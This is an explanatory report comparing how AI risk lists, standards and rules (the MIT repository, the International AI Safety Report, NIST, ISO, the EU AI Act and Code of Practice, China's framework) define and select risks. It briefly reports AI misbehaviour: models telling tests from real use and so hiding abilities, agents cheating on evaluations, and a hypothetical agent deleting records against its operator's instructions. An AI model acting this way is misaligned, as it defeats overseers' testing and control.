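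A count of mentions also doesn't measure how likely or severe a harm is. Several of the same researchers studied likelihood and severity in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts placed dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (races in which developers cut corners on safety) among the five most likely sources of the most severe harm in the next five years. Only about a quarter of the repository's documents mention dangerous capabilities, and about a fifth mention competitive dynamics.

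If current trends continue, the experts also expect 18 of the 24 risks to have at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. A single hurricane can cost more than $100 billion, so a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in this sense is not a 10 percent chance of mass death.

The repository is better evidence of what people normally put on a general list of AI risks. Such a list covers 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and the broadest covers 20. Since most lists leave out most subdomains, a list's omission of a harm is weak evidence that its authors think the harm unimportant. For example, the British discussion paper names worse employment but not environmental harm, while the 2024 document on generative AI from NIST, the US standards agency, does the reverse.

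Other researchers now use the categories to measure what institutions pay attention to. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the MIT team and CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, matched more than 1,000 governance documents to these categories and to related taxonomies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, a companion database, does something similar for 2,206 proposed countermeasures, and another study applies the categories to companies' investor filings. The scheme groups job loss with inequality, so researchers who rely on it will find it hard to separate the two.

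### The International AI Safety Report in 2025 and 2026

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the assessment. Its writers have full discretion over the content and do not recommend policies.

An early version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), defined risk much as Guide 51 does. It listed some kinds of misuse despite evidence that these "may currently not be serious risks at all", because its writers wanted a comprehensive overview. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 13 sections on risks. The second, from February 2026, has eight.

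| Category | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
| | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| | Bias | No section |
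| | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| | Global AI research and development divide | No section |
| | Market concentration and single points of failure | No section |
| | Risks to the environment | No section |
| | Risks to privacy | No section |
| | Risks of copyright infringement | No section |
| | No section | Risks to human autonomy |

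The four kinds of misuse stayed in, as did loss of control and labor. The largest cuts were among the systemic risks, which Bengio and colleagues define as the results of widespread AI use across society and the economy. They warn in a footnote that the EU's AI Act uses the term differently. An expert witness in the Musk v. OpenAI trial also divided AI risk into misuse, malfunction and systemic effects.

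Bengio and colleagues say the new edition is narrower and focuses on "emerging risks", which they define as "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". They narrowed it after extensive consultation, and Bengio writes in the foreword that a narrower report "complements other efforts", such as the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The report also refers to the Bletchley summit declaration, which distinguished safety risks at the frontier, such as misuse and problems of control, from wider effects on human rights, fairness and privacy.

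This reason explains some of the cuts better than others. The 2025 edition listed biased outputs and privacy violations among well-established harms, so a report on the least settled questions can reasonably omit them. But the 2025 edition also listed scams and unreliable answers as well established, and the 2026 edition covers both.

Electricity is a difficult case. Shortly before the 2025 edition came out, OpenAI announced test results for a much stronger model called o3, and Bengio added a note saying they were relevant to labor market effects, loss of control and energy use. Building and running the most capable models takes enormous computing power, so energy use is also an issue at the frontier. One could argue that a model's effect on jobs depends on what it can do, while its effect on the environment depends on how much computing it needs and where the power comes from. That would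 justify the cut, but Bengio and colleagues do not make this argument. Their executive summary mentions energy as one of the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress by 2030.

The section on labor has become more specific. The 2025 edition warned that many people could lose their current jobs, though many economists expected new jobs to make up for some or all of the losses. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported early evidence that there was no effect on overall employment but that demand for early-career workers was falling in some exposed occupations, such as writing. The new section on human autonomy also relies on early evidence, for instance that people who depend on AI tools may think less critically. On loss of control, both editions concluded that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities. The 2026 edition added that models had become more likely to distinguish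 tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities. Its evidence ends in November 2025, so it misses a year of rapid progress.

Because of the report's omissions, a minister who relies on it for a scientific summary will need another source on electricity. The omissions do not prevent any government from regulating data centers, because the report recommends no policies.

### Lists drawn from rules and from developers

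*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compiles AI risks from eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and mainland China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. Researchers read the documents line by line and did not use language models, to avoid invented entries. The government policies had to include some binding restrictions. The company documents were acceptable-use policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model.

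The researchers found 314 categories of risk and grouped them into 45 broader ones, then 16, then four: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. Some of the 314 are very specific. For example, Google's rules for its Gemma models forbid unlicensed accounting, which no other developer's policy mentions, so it became its own category.

When Slattery and colleagues coded this taxonomy, they found that it included worse employment but not environmental harm or anything from the domain of AI system safety. Most of these omissions follow from the choice of documents. Acceptable-use policies restrict what customers do, which leaves out electricity consumption and models that pursue their own goals. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* covers only what companies legally prohibit, so it also excludes the policies they use to decide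 whether a model is too dangerous to release, which are more likely to cover loss of control. The closest category to loss of control is the unsafe operation of autonomous systems, which only six of the 13 sets of company policies discuss. More than ten cover attacks on the security of computer systems.

DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70 percent of the 45 middle-level categories, but broader coverage is not always better. For example, Chinese regulators push companies to prohibit content "subverting state power", which the researchers describe as censorship.

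Developers also write about risk in model cards, the descriptions they attach to models on the website Hugging Face. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* collected 461,181 of these cards in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks or limitations, and 96 percent of those sections were exact duplicates of others. Nearly 53,000 cards left the template's request for information about risks in place. The paper used GPT-4o to extract risks from the 2,672 cards with original text, and listed 2,863 risks after removing repetitions.

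They compared these with the 967 risks then in the MIT repository and with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm from AI. Developers wrote mostly about technical issues such as a model's limitations, safety and bias. These account for more than half of the harms in the incidents. Academic researchers concentrated on governance, social effects and threats to human agency, which account for less than 15 percent. The largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, and the study found that both groups pay too little attention to these.

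This last finding can be true even though 73 percent of the documents in the MIT repository name misuse, because *The AI Model Risk Catalog* counts individual risks, and only 16 percent of the repository's risks concern misuse. A framework that lists fraud as one of 30 risks counts fully toward the 73 percent but adds very little to the 16 percent.

The 15 percent figure for social harms is weaker evidence than it appears, because a slow decline in hiring or growing strain on a power grid rarely produces a news story about one AI system that failed. The search of the model cards could also miss evidence of such harms, because it targeted sections on subjects such as risks, limitations, bias, misuse and safety, and a developer might report a model's electricity use under a separate heading.

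### Why the lists differ

Suppose all these researchers agreed on what happened at the imaginary company with the data center, the layoffs, the thief and the disobedient agent. Slattery and colleagues would have a category for each of the four. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues would assess the theft, the agent and the layoffs, but not the data center's electricity use. AIR 2024 would certainly include the theft, and the AI Incident Database would include the theft and the agent's damage if a newspaper reported them.

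The lists differ partly because they have different purposes. Slattery and colleagues want a complete common vocabulary, so they consider a missing risk a defect. Bengio's group writes for governments, and every additional subject takes space and reviewers' time from the others. AIR 2024 is meant for testing models, and *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety benchmark, uses AIR 2024's 314 categories to organize its tests. A tester can find out whether a model will help with a scam by asking it to, but can't find out that way whether the model will eliminate call center jobs.

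The lists also describe different things. A model card covers one model, an acceptable-use policy covers what customers do, and an incident is a single event. Unemployment and strain on the power grid come from many companies at once, so they don't fit such lists. Bengio and colleagues can include labor because their systemic category covers the technology as a whole, and it could have included electricity too.

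The two lists also differ in the evidence needed for inclusion. A risk can enter the MIT repository if it appears in one qualifying publication, and the repository's subdomain for the welfare of AI systems is based on two documents. Bengio and colleagues accept laboratory studies, modeling and theoretical arguments about harms that have not yet happened. A list limited to recorded incidents would have to leave out loss of control until a system had escaped human control.

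## How standards bodies in the United States, Europe and China define AI risk

Unlike expert lists of AI risks, a standard can bind a company once a contract or a law refers to it, so it matters which harms it covers. In the United States, NIST counts environmental damage as an AI risk, but the White House has told it to remove references to climate change. European standards writers have to adapt standards about risks to companies so that they fit a law about risks to people. The risks in China's framework include misuse, loss of control, job loss, and the use of electricity and other resources.

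### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A standard sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a bicycle helmet or documenting a piece of software. Some standards set measurable limits, while others, including most of those on AI risk, describe a process for an organization to follow. Publishing a standard does not make it mandatory. In the OECD's catalog of AI policies, the entry *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists the best-known American example as voluntary and non-binding.

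A contract can make a voluntary standard binding. A hospital that buys diagnostic software may require the supplier to comply with ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organization should manage AI. If the supplier signs and then ignores the standard, the hospital can sue for breach of contract. Governments can set similar conditions when they buy AI, and they buy enough to affect a whole market. In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House told federal agencies to buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of ideological bias. Companies don't have to meet that condition, but they will lose the government as a customer if they don't.

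Statutes can also cite a standard directly. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 forbids, among other things, developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company that discovers a violation through its own review has a defense if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's guidance on generative AI, or with another recognized framework. Because the act refers to the most recent version, NIST can change what one form of the defense requires without a vote by the Texas legislature.

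The EU relies more heavily on standards. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, the authorities must presume that a system meets the Act's requirements if it follows a "harmonised standard" covering them. European standards organizations write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission then recognizes them in the EU's Official Journal. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but they then have to show for themselves how their systems meet the requirements.

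Regulators can give a standard weight even when no law mentions it. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, expects that NIST's draft guidance on AI and cybersecurity may become a benchmark for judging whether a company has been diligent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, published its own framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI (OCC (2026)). Its 16 components include privacy, cybersecurity and outside suppliers, and none of the headings concerns jobs or electricity.

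Critics worry that voluntary rules become a substitute for law. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) warns of a decade of voluntary commitments without enforceable accountability.

### The NIST framework and its generative AI profile

Congress asked for an AI risk framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST developed it through a public request for information, three workshops and two drafts, and released it on January 26, 2023. It is meant for organizations of any size in any industry.

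NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) combines Guide 51's definition of risk with ISO 31000's idea that a risk can also be positive. It sorts potential harm into three groups. Harm to people covers damage to individuals' rights, safety or economic opportunity, discrimination against groups, and harm to society, such as damage to democratic participation. Harm to organizations covers disrupted business, security breaches, lost money and damaged reputations. Harm to ecosystems covers damage to the global financial system, supply chains, natural resources and the environment.

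NIST's framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company that uses a chatbot for customer service would first decide who is responsible for it (govern). It would then list the people and things the chatbot could affect, including the neighbors of its data center (map). Next it would test how often the safeguards fail and record how much electricity the system uses (measure), and finally decide which problems to deal with first (manage). NIST asks organizations to assess and document the environmental impact of training and running models, but sets no limit on electricity use and does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable.

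The 2023 text covers the four harms unevenly. NIST puts misuse under security, electricity use under environmental impact, and control over systems under safety, where it recommends being able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended function. Layoffs would fit only under "economic opportunity", which NIST mentions without discussing automation.

In July 2024 NIST added a companion document for generative AI, as NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's web page on the project, records. This profile lists twelve risks:

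- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning false statements that a model presents confidently
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- loss of data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenization
- problems in how people relate to AI systems, such as relying on them too much
- damage to the integrity of information, including disinformation
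- weaker information security, including easier cyberattacks
- infringement of intellectual property
- obscene or abusive content
- problems with components from outside suppliers

The environmental entry concerns the computing power needed to train and run models. NIST cited an estimate that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 round-trip flights between San Francisco and New York.

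The profile omits loss of control because NIST limited it to risks that already had empirical evidence and set aside speculative risks from more advanced systems. This rule does not explain why job loss is missing, since there was some evidence of it in 2024. A more likely reason is that the profile suggests actions for organizations that develop or use AI. These organizations can filter a model's output or measure its electricity use, but an employer that installs a chatbot to cut staff is unlikely to see the smaller staff as a problem to manage.

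### What NIST has changed since 2025

In the AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The instruction appears in a section on free speech, where the administration argues that AI should be free of ideological bias. The administration objects to a federal agency treating these subjects as AI risks, but it does not claim there that data centers have no effect on the climate or that false information does no harm.

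NIST had not published a revised framework by early December 2026. In a March 27 briefing for its outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) quoted the instruction and listed the revision as work still to come. The 2023 text remains online with a notice that an update is in progress. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audited the plan's 103 recommendations and counted seven as completed and 54 as partly implemented as of August 27. It could not verify another 33 from public sources, and it does not mention the framework.

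How much the revision will remove depends on how NIST reads the instruction. NIST can easily find the passages on diversity, which ask organizations to prioritize diversity, equity and inclusion among the staff who manage AI risks, and could delete them while keeping fairness as a characteristic of trustworthy AI. The environmental passages refer to the environment, the planet and sustainability in general, so NIST could leave them almost intact under a narrow reading or remove electricity use from the framework altogether under a broad one. The instruction mentions only the framework, but the generative AI profile discusses disinformation at greater length. If NIST revises the profile too, the Texas defense will also change.

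NIST's other work gives a better idea of its priorities. The March briefing describes tests of models' abilities in software engineering and mathematics, their usefulness for cyber, chemical and biological attacks, and how easily an attacker can hijack an AI agent. As the Action Plan asked, NIST also examines whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions. So the agency still studies misleading output when a foreign government is thought to be behind it, even though it is under orders to remove the general term "misinformation".

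Sheh and Stanley (2026) wrote *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note that NIST published in April, for a planned profile on critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. They write that operators will adopt AI to meet demand for safety, security, reliability, capacity and efficiency. In this setting, electricity is mainly something that AI helps to supply.

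On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, and NIST's documents have used the new name since the autumn. According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The AI Risk Management Framework keeps its old title, even on NIST's renamed topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017).

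*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written by NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. An agent that deletes payment records after its operator told it to leave them alone would qualify. A chatbot that a thief tricks into emptying accounts would not, because the thief instructed it to do so.

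NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on attacks against AI systems and on harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. A week later, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, with a new index for attacks on agents. Misuse and loss of control therefore now have separate guidance, while the environmental passages have yet to be revised.

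### ISO's standards and the EU's AI Act

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 23894, their guidance on AI risk management, in 2023. Because it builds on ISO 31000, it starts from an organization's own objectives, while the EU AI Act starts from people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Applying the two approaches to the same facts can lead to opposite results.

Suppose a company builds an AI tool to rank applicants for its jobs. The tool saves $500,000 a year in recruiters' time. Each year 2,000 qualified men and 2,000 qualified women apply. The tool learned from past hires, most of whom were men, and it recommends 50 percent of the qualified men for an interview but only 30 percent of the qualified women. If it treated the women like the men, more of them would get an interview:

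2,000 × (50% − 30%) = 400 women a year

The company's objective is to fill its jobs cheaply with competent people, and the tool does this. Its lawyers see a 5 percent chance each year of losing a discrimination case, which would cost $1 million. On average, the company still gains:

$500,000 − (5% × $1,000,000) = $450,000 a year

A manager following ISO 31000 could identify the lawsuit as a risk, estimate it, decide that the company can accept it and record the decision. The manager could also buy insurance, which would protect the company but not help the 400 women. Partly for this reason, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the structure of ISO 31000 but takes the substance of its approach from Guide 51. It counts only measures that reduce harm, so it excludes accepting a risk or transferring it to someone else.

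The company would not meet the requirements of Article 9 of the AI Act. The Act classifies tools that select job applicants as high-risk, and their providers must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them until what remains is acceptable. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right, and the company's savings do not offset a violation of it. Conversely, a fair tool that cost twice its budget would be a problem under ISO 31000 but would not matter under Article 9.

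Under ISO 31000, the company could still take the women into account by making fair hiring one of its objectives, and it would then reject the tool as well. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. But the organization decides how much weight to give the result, and no ISO rule sets a limit on how much discrimination is acceptable.

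This difference is a problem for the European standards. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organizations CEN and CENELEC, is writing the harmonised standards, including one on risk management (draft prEN 18228). If the committee copied ISO's definition, authorities might have to presume that a company complied with the Act even if it had protected only itself. The Commission therefore requested a standard on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

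JTC 21 has missed the deadline for the harmonised standards and is still working on them, according to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026), which draws on some sources consulted in October 2026. In July an amendment to the Act, part of the Digital Omnibus package, took effect and postponed the duties for tools such as the hiring program until December 2027. Companies that want to prepare before the standards are finished can use the text of Article 9 and a set of ISO standards that do not quite fit it.

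Golpayegani and colleagues had the same difficulty when they built a machine-readable vocabulary of AI risks so that companies can document risks consistently. They used the ISO standards most likely to serve as a basis for the European ones, and revised their work through seven versions of the Act. They warn that even the harmonised standards may not match the Act's terms completely. Their vocabulary leaves out general-purpose models, which the Act covers under a separate system based on systemic risk.

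According to Ziosi and colleagues, ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 fit general-purpose models poorly because they mainly address narrow AI systems, meaning those built for one task, such as ranking applicants. The first step in these standards is to define what the system is for, which is hard when users put a model to many purposes that its developer did not foresee.

Electricity use and layoffs mostly fall outside Article 9, unless they damage someone's health or violate a fundamental right. In Article 40, the legislators asked for separate standards on documenting and reducing the energy that AI systems consume, but they set no requirement to reduce its effects to an acceptable level.

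### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260, China's main committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 in September 2025. The Chinese word in the title, *anquan*, means both safety and security, so the framework treats accidents, crime and threats to the state as one subject.

Version 2.0 sorts risks into three groups. Some come from the technology itself, such as flawed algorithms or contaminated training data. Others come from its use, including cyberattacks, fraud and help with chemical, biological, nuclear or missile weapons. The third group, which version 2.0 added as a separate category, covers the wider effects of AI use on society, the environment and ethics.

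This third group includes employment and resources. The framework says that AI changes the structure of employment and reduces demand for some kinds of labor. It also warns that disorderly construction of computing facilities consumes electricity and other resources and upsets the balance of supply and demand. This is a planning concern, distinct from the carbon emissions in NIST's profile.

The third group also includes loss of control, the possibility that future systems might become self-aware and escape human control. Version 2.0 added preventing loss of control to its guiding principles. It did not follow NIST's 2024 rule of excluding risks that lacked empirical evidence.

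The framework is guidance, however, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. TC260's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024) has had more practical force, because the authorities have used it to review chatbots before their public release. It lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of others' rights. Providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and show that at least 90 percent of its answers are acceptable. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025. The list omits job loss, resource use and loss of control, so China's broad definition of AI risk is in the framework, which has less force.

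In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, first published in *China Daily* two days before version 2.0 came out, Dong (2025) argues that governments compete over the definition of AI risk itself. Dong, who writes for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, thinks that the United States emphasizes existential risk from frontier models because this makes American companies essential partners, that Europe emphasizes ethics because it is good at regulation, and that China presents AI safety as a global public good to challenge Western dominance. In Dong's view, governments first choose a story about risk and then look for technical threats that fit it.

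The order to NIST supports part of Dong's argument, since the White House changed the list of risks without disputing that the harms existed. But Dong's description of the United States does not fit the 2023 framework, which covered discrimination and the environment and included little about existential risk. American policy has changed with the administration, which suggests that domestic politics matters at least as much as international rivalry. Dong considers a single global definition neither achievable nor necessary, and would let national frameworks compete and countries learn from one another. That could produce useful comparisons, although a company selling the same hiring tool in all three markets would have to assess it three times.

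| Harm | NIST framework, 2023 | NIST generative AI profile, 2024 | AI Act, Article 9 | China's framework 2.0, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Yes, as environmental impact | Yes | Only if it harms health, safety or rights | Yes, as strain on resources |
| Job loss | Only as lost "economic opportunity" | No | Only if it harms health, safety or rights | Yes |
| Misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes, if reasonably foreseeable | Yes |
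| Loss of control | In part, as the ability to shut a system down | No | Only if it harms health, safety or rights | Yes |

### A broad standard or a narrow, testable one

The best argument for a broad standard is that effects left out at the start of risk management are missed later. Ziosi and colleagues describe five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. During planning, an organization decides which effects to consider and whom to consult. If it leaves out the applicants or the data center's neighbors, nobody will later measure the effect on them or ask whether it is acceptable. A long list of harms is an easy way to prevent such omissions. NIST's 2023 description of AI systems as "socio-technical" also supports a broad standard, for the same reason that the Knight Institute's scholars gave against relying on tests of single models.

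A company can comply with a broad standard without changing anything. It can, for example, document how much electricity its data center uses and do nothing more. A customer or a court would struggle to judge whether the company had managed the risk well, because NIST has set no level that would count as failure. A broad standard can also be as one-sided as a narrow one. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces guidance that covers many technologies, including AI, but expresses their risks in financial, mission and reputational terms so that executives can compare them. In the hiring example, such a comparison would include the 400 women mainly as the cost of a possible lawsuit.

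Narrow standards are easier to check. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on November 24, NIST asks for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much more people can do with an AI model than without it. In a typical study, researchers give one group a model and another group only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, and compare how well they complete the same task. Other researchers can repeat the study, and an official can set a limit on the result. NIST is also building shared tools for other kinds of testing, including a platform introduced in July that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

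Even precise tests can mislead. In its March briefing, NIST reported that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt their methods, and that AI agents try to cheat on standardized evaluations. A narrow standard helps outsiders only if they can read it. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, so the public could not tell which dangers the government had chosen to test for.

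Electricity use can be measured, so a preference for testable standards would not justify leaving it out. Data centers have meters, and a standard could require developers to report the kilowatt-hours they use to train a model or to answer a thousand questions. These figures would be easier to verify than most claims about bias or weapons. Meter readings alone can't show how much climate damage the electricity causes, because that depends on how it was generated.

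Job loss is harder to include because testing a model does not reveal it. A standards body could still ask employers to estimate the number of dismissals before they introduce a system and to publish the actual number a year later.

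## Systemic risk in the EU code for general-purpose AI

Article 9 of the AI Act applies to AI systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring. For the general-purpose models behind chatbots, the EU's legislators wrote separate rules that depend on a narrower term, "systemic risk". They defined it in one sentence and left the details to a Code of Practice. Independent experts published three drafts of the Code and a final version between November 2024 and July 2025, cutting the list of risks that every signatory must assess from six to four. They kept loss of control on the list throughout but removed discrimination, and the politicians who had negotiated the Act protested. The list never included electricity use or job loss, though the final Code still requires companies to consider the environment and economic security.

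### The definition and the duties that depend on it

Article 3(65) of the Act combines four conditions:

- There must be a risk, which the Act defines as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity.
- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Under Article 3(64), these are capabilities that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced models, so the bar rises as models improve.
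- The risk must have a significant impact on the EU's market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- The impact must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the developer of a model through the companies that build products on it to their customers.

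The definition doesn't mention the environment or employment. A risk of harm to either could qualify as systemic through its effect on society as a whole, but only if it also meets the other conditions.

The term "systemic risk" helps decide which models the strictest rules cover and which risks their providers must deal with. Under Article 51, a model belongs to the class "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The authorities presume that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. CSET counts GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now old models, in this class. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria that include its number of users.

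Article 55(1) gives the providers of these models four duties. They must test the models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and they must assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the EU. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, and keep the models secure against theft and intrusion. Only the testing and the risk assessment depend on the definition of systemic risk. A provider has to report a serious incident whether or not the harm would have qualified. (A separate duty to document energy consumption does not depend on the definition either.)

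The Code describes one way to fulfill these duties. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every provider of such a model, and those who don't sign must show compliance another way. CSET overstates the incentive to sign by calling it a "presumption of conformity". The Act reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, and signatories of the Code acknowledge that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

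### From six risks to four

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups to write the Code with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, and Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, chaired the group on technical safeguards.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) lists six risks for signatories to treat as systemic: cyber offence, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Signatories "may" identify further risks, for example to environmental resources or economic stability. The chairs asked for help deciding which criteria make a risk systemic, which risks to add first, and how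 to deal with AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and intimate images made without consent.

The replies raised different concerns. ALLAI's *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024) lists risks including worker displacement, loss of skills and environmental impact. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, complained that the chairs had favored theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood over documented harm to fundamental rights (CDT 2024). Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a set of comments from December 2024, similarly warns that if companies spend heavily on the listed categories, they may neglect systemic risks for which there is better recent evidence.

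The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the chairs published on December 19, 2024, listed five risks. The chairs had merged automated AI research into loss of control, which they renamed "loss of human oversight", and had narrowed discrimination to large-scale illegal discrimination that arises from a model's own tendencies, leaving out deliberate misuse. Signatories now had to consider a set of additional risks, such as privacy infringements and large-scale harm to economic stability or the environment. The chairs said they had chosen the five by applying the conditions in Article 3(65) and also asking whether major international frameworks recognized the risk, whether a model's provider could assess it, and whether anyone had already done so. These practical tests count against job loss, because a provider cannot measure it by examining the model.

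In a note on this draft, the AI Office questioned whether the list belonged in the Code. Systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code, so official guidelines might be a better place to define it.

In March 2025 the chairs cut the list to four. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and, under its old name, loss of control. It puts discrimination in an appendix of risks "for potential consideration", along with privacy, freedom of expression, child abuse images, the environment, financial stability and others. The chairs explained that they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, as Article 3(65) requires, and that they considered some of the omitted risks serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI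 Act or other laws".

The final Code, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, keeps the same four risks. In the table, "listed" means that every signatory must assess the risk.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
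| Manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Loss of control | Listed | Listed, as loss of human oversight | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Discrimination | Listed | Listed, if illegal | For potential consideration | Example to draw on |
| Privacy | Signatories may add it | Signatories must consider it | For potential consideration | Example to draw on |
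| Environment | Signatories may add it | Signatories must consider it | For potential consideration | Example to draw on |
| Economic harm | Signatories may add it | Signatories must consider it | For potential consideration, as financial instability | Example to draw on, as economic security |
| Job loss | Not named | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Most of the final list concerns misuse on a large scale. The entry on cyber offence covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", and the one on manipulation covers attempts to influence large populations or powerful decision-makers. The March draft mentioned large-scale fraud under manipulation, but the final text does not. A thief who talks a chatbot into emptying a few customers' accounts therefore does not pose a systemic risk, whereas a model that let thousands of unskilled people break into banks would.

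### What the final Code requires for other harms

The safety chapter of the final Code, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, requires signatories to treat the four specified risks as systemic and to look for others.

Signatories first list the risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. Appendix 1.1 sets out five types to work from: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Signatories "will draw upon" a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security, public mental health, democratic processes and the concentration of power. They must also take account of incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office. They then analyze the nature and sources of each listed risk and decide which ones are systemic. For each systemic risk, they write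 scenarios of how it could come about, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable.

A signatory must therefore consider environmental risks and discrimination, but it can then drop either one. The decision depends mainly on three "essential characteristics" in Appendix 1.2.1, taken from Article 3(65): the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain. Six further characteristics, such as speed and irreversibility, only contribute to the analysis.

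Loss of control has all three characteristics, at least in the drafters' view. They define it loosely as people losing reliable control of a model, and they trace it to abilities that weaker models lack, such as self-replication and deception. A model that escaped control could do great damage, and a flaw in it could reach every product built on it. It is doubtful whether the harm is reasonably foreseeable, because experts disagree widely about its likelihood. But loss of control is a specified risk, so signatories can't leave it out because of that doubt.

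Job loss probably has two of the characteristics of systemic risk. Large layoffs would affect the European market, and they could spread along the value chain as thousands of firms built automation on one model. Whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities depends on the job. Older and cheaper models can already answer routine customer questions, so a company doesn't need a frontier model to replace its call center with a chatbot. But if only the most advanced models can do a software developer's work, the loss of developers' jobs would be specific to their capabilities. A conscientious signatory could reasonably list that loss under economic security. The Code contains no instruction to do so, and a company that sells automation has little reason to do it voluntarily.

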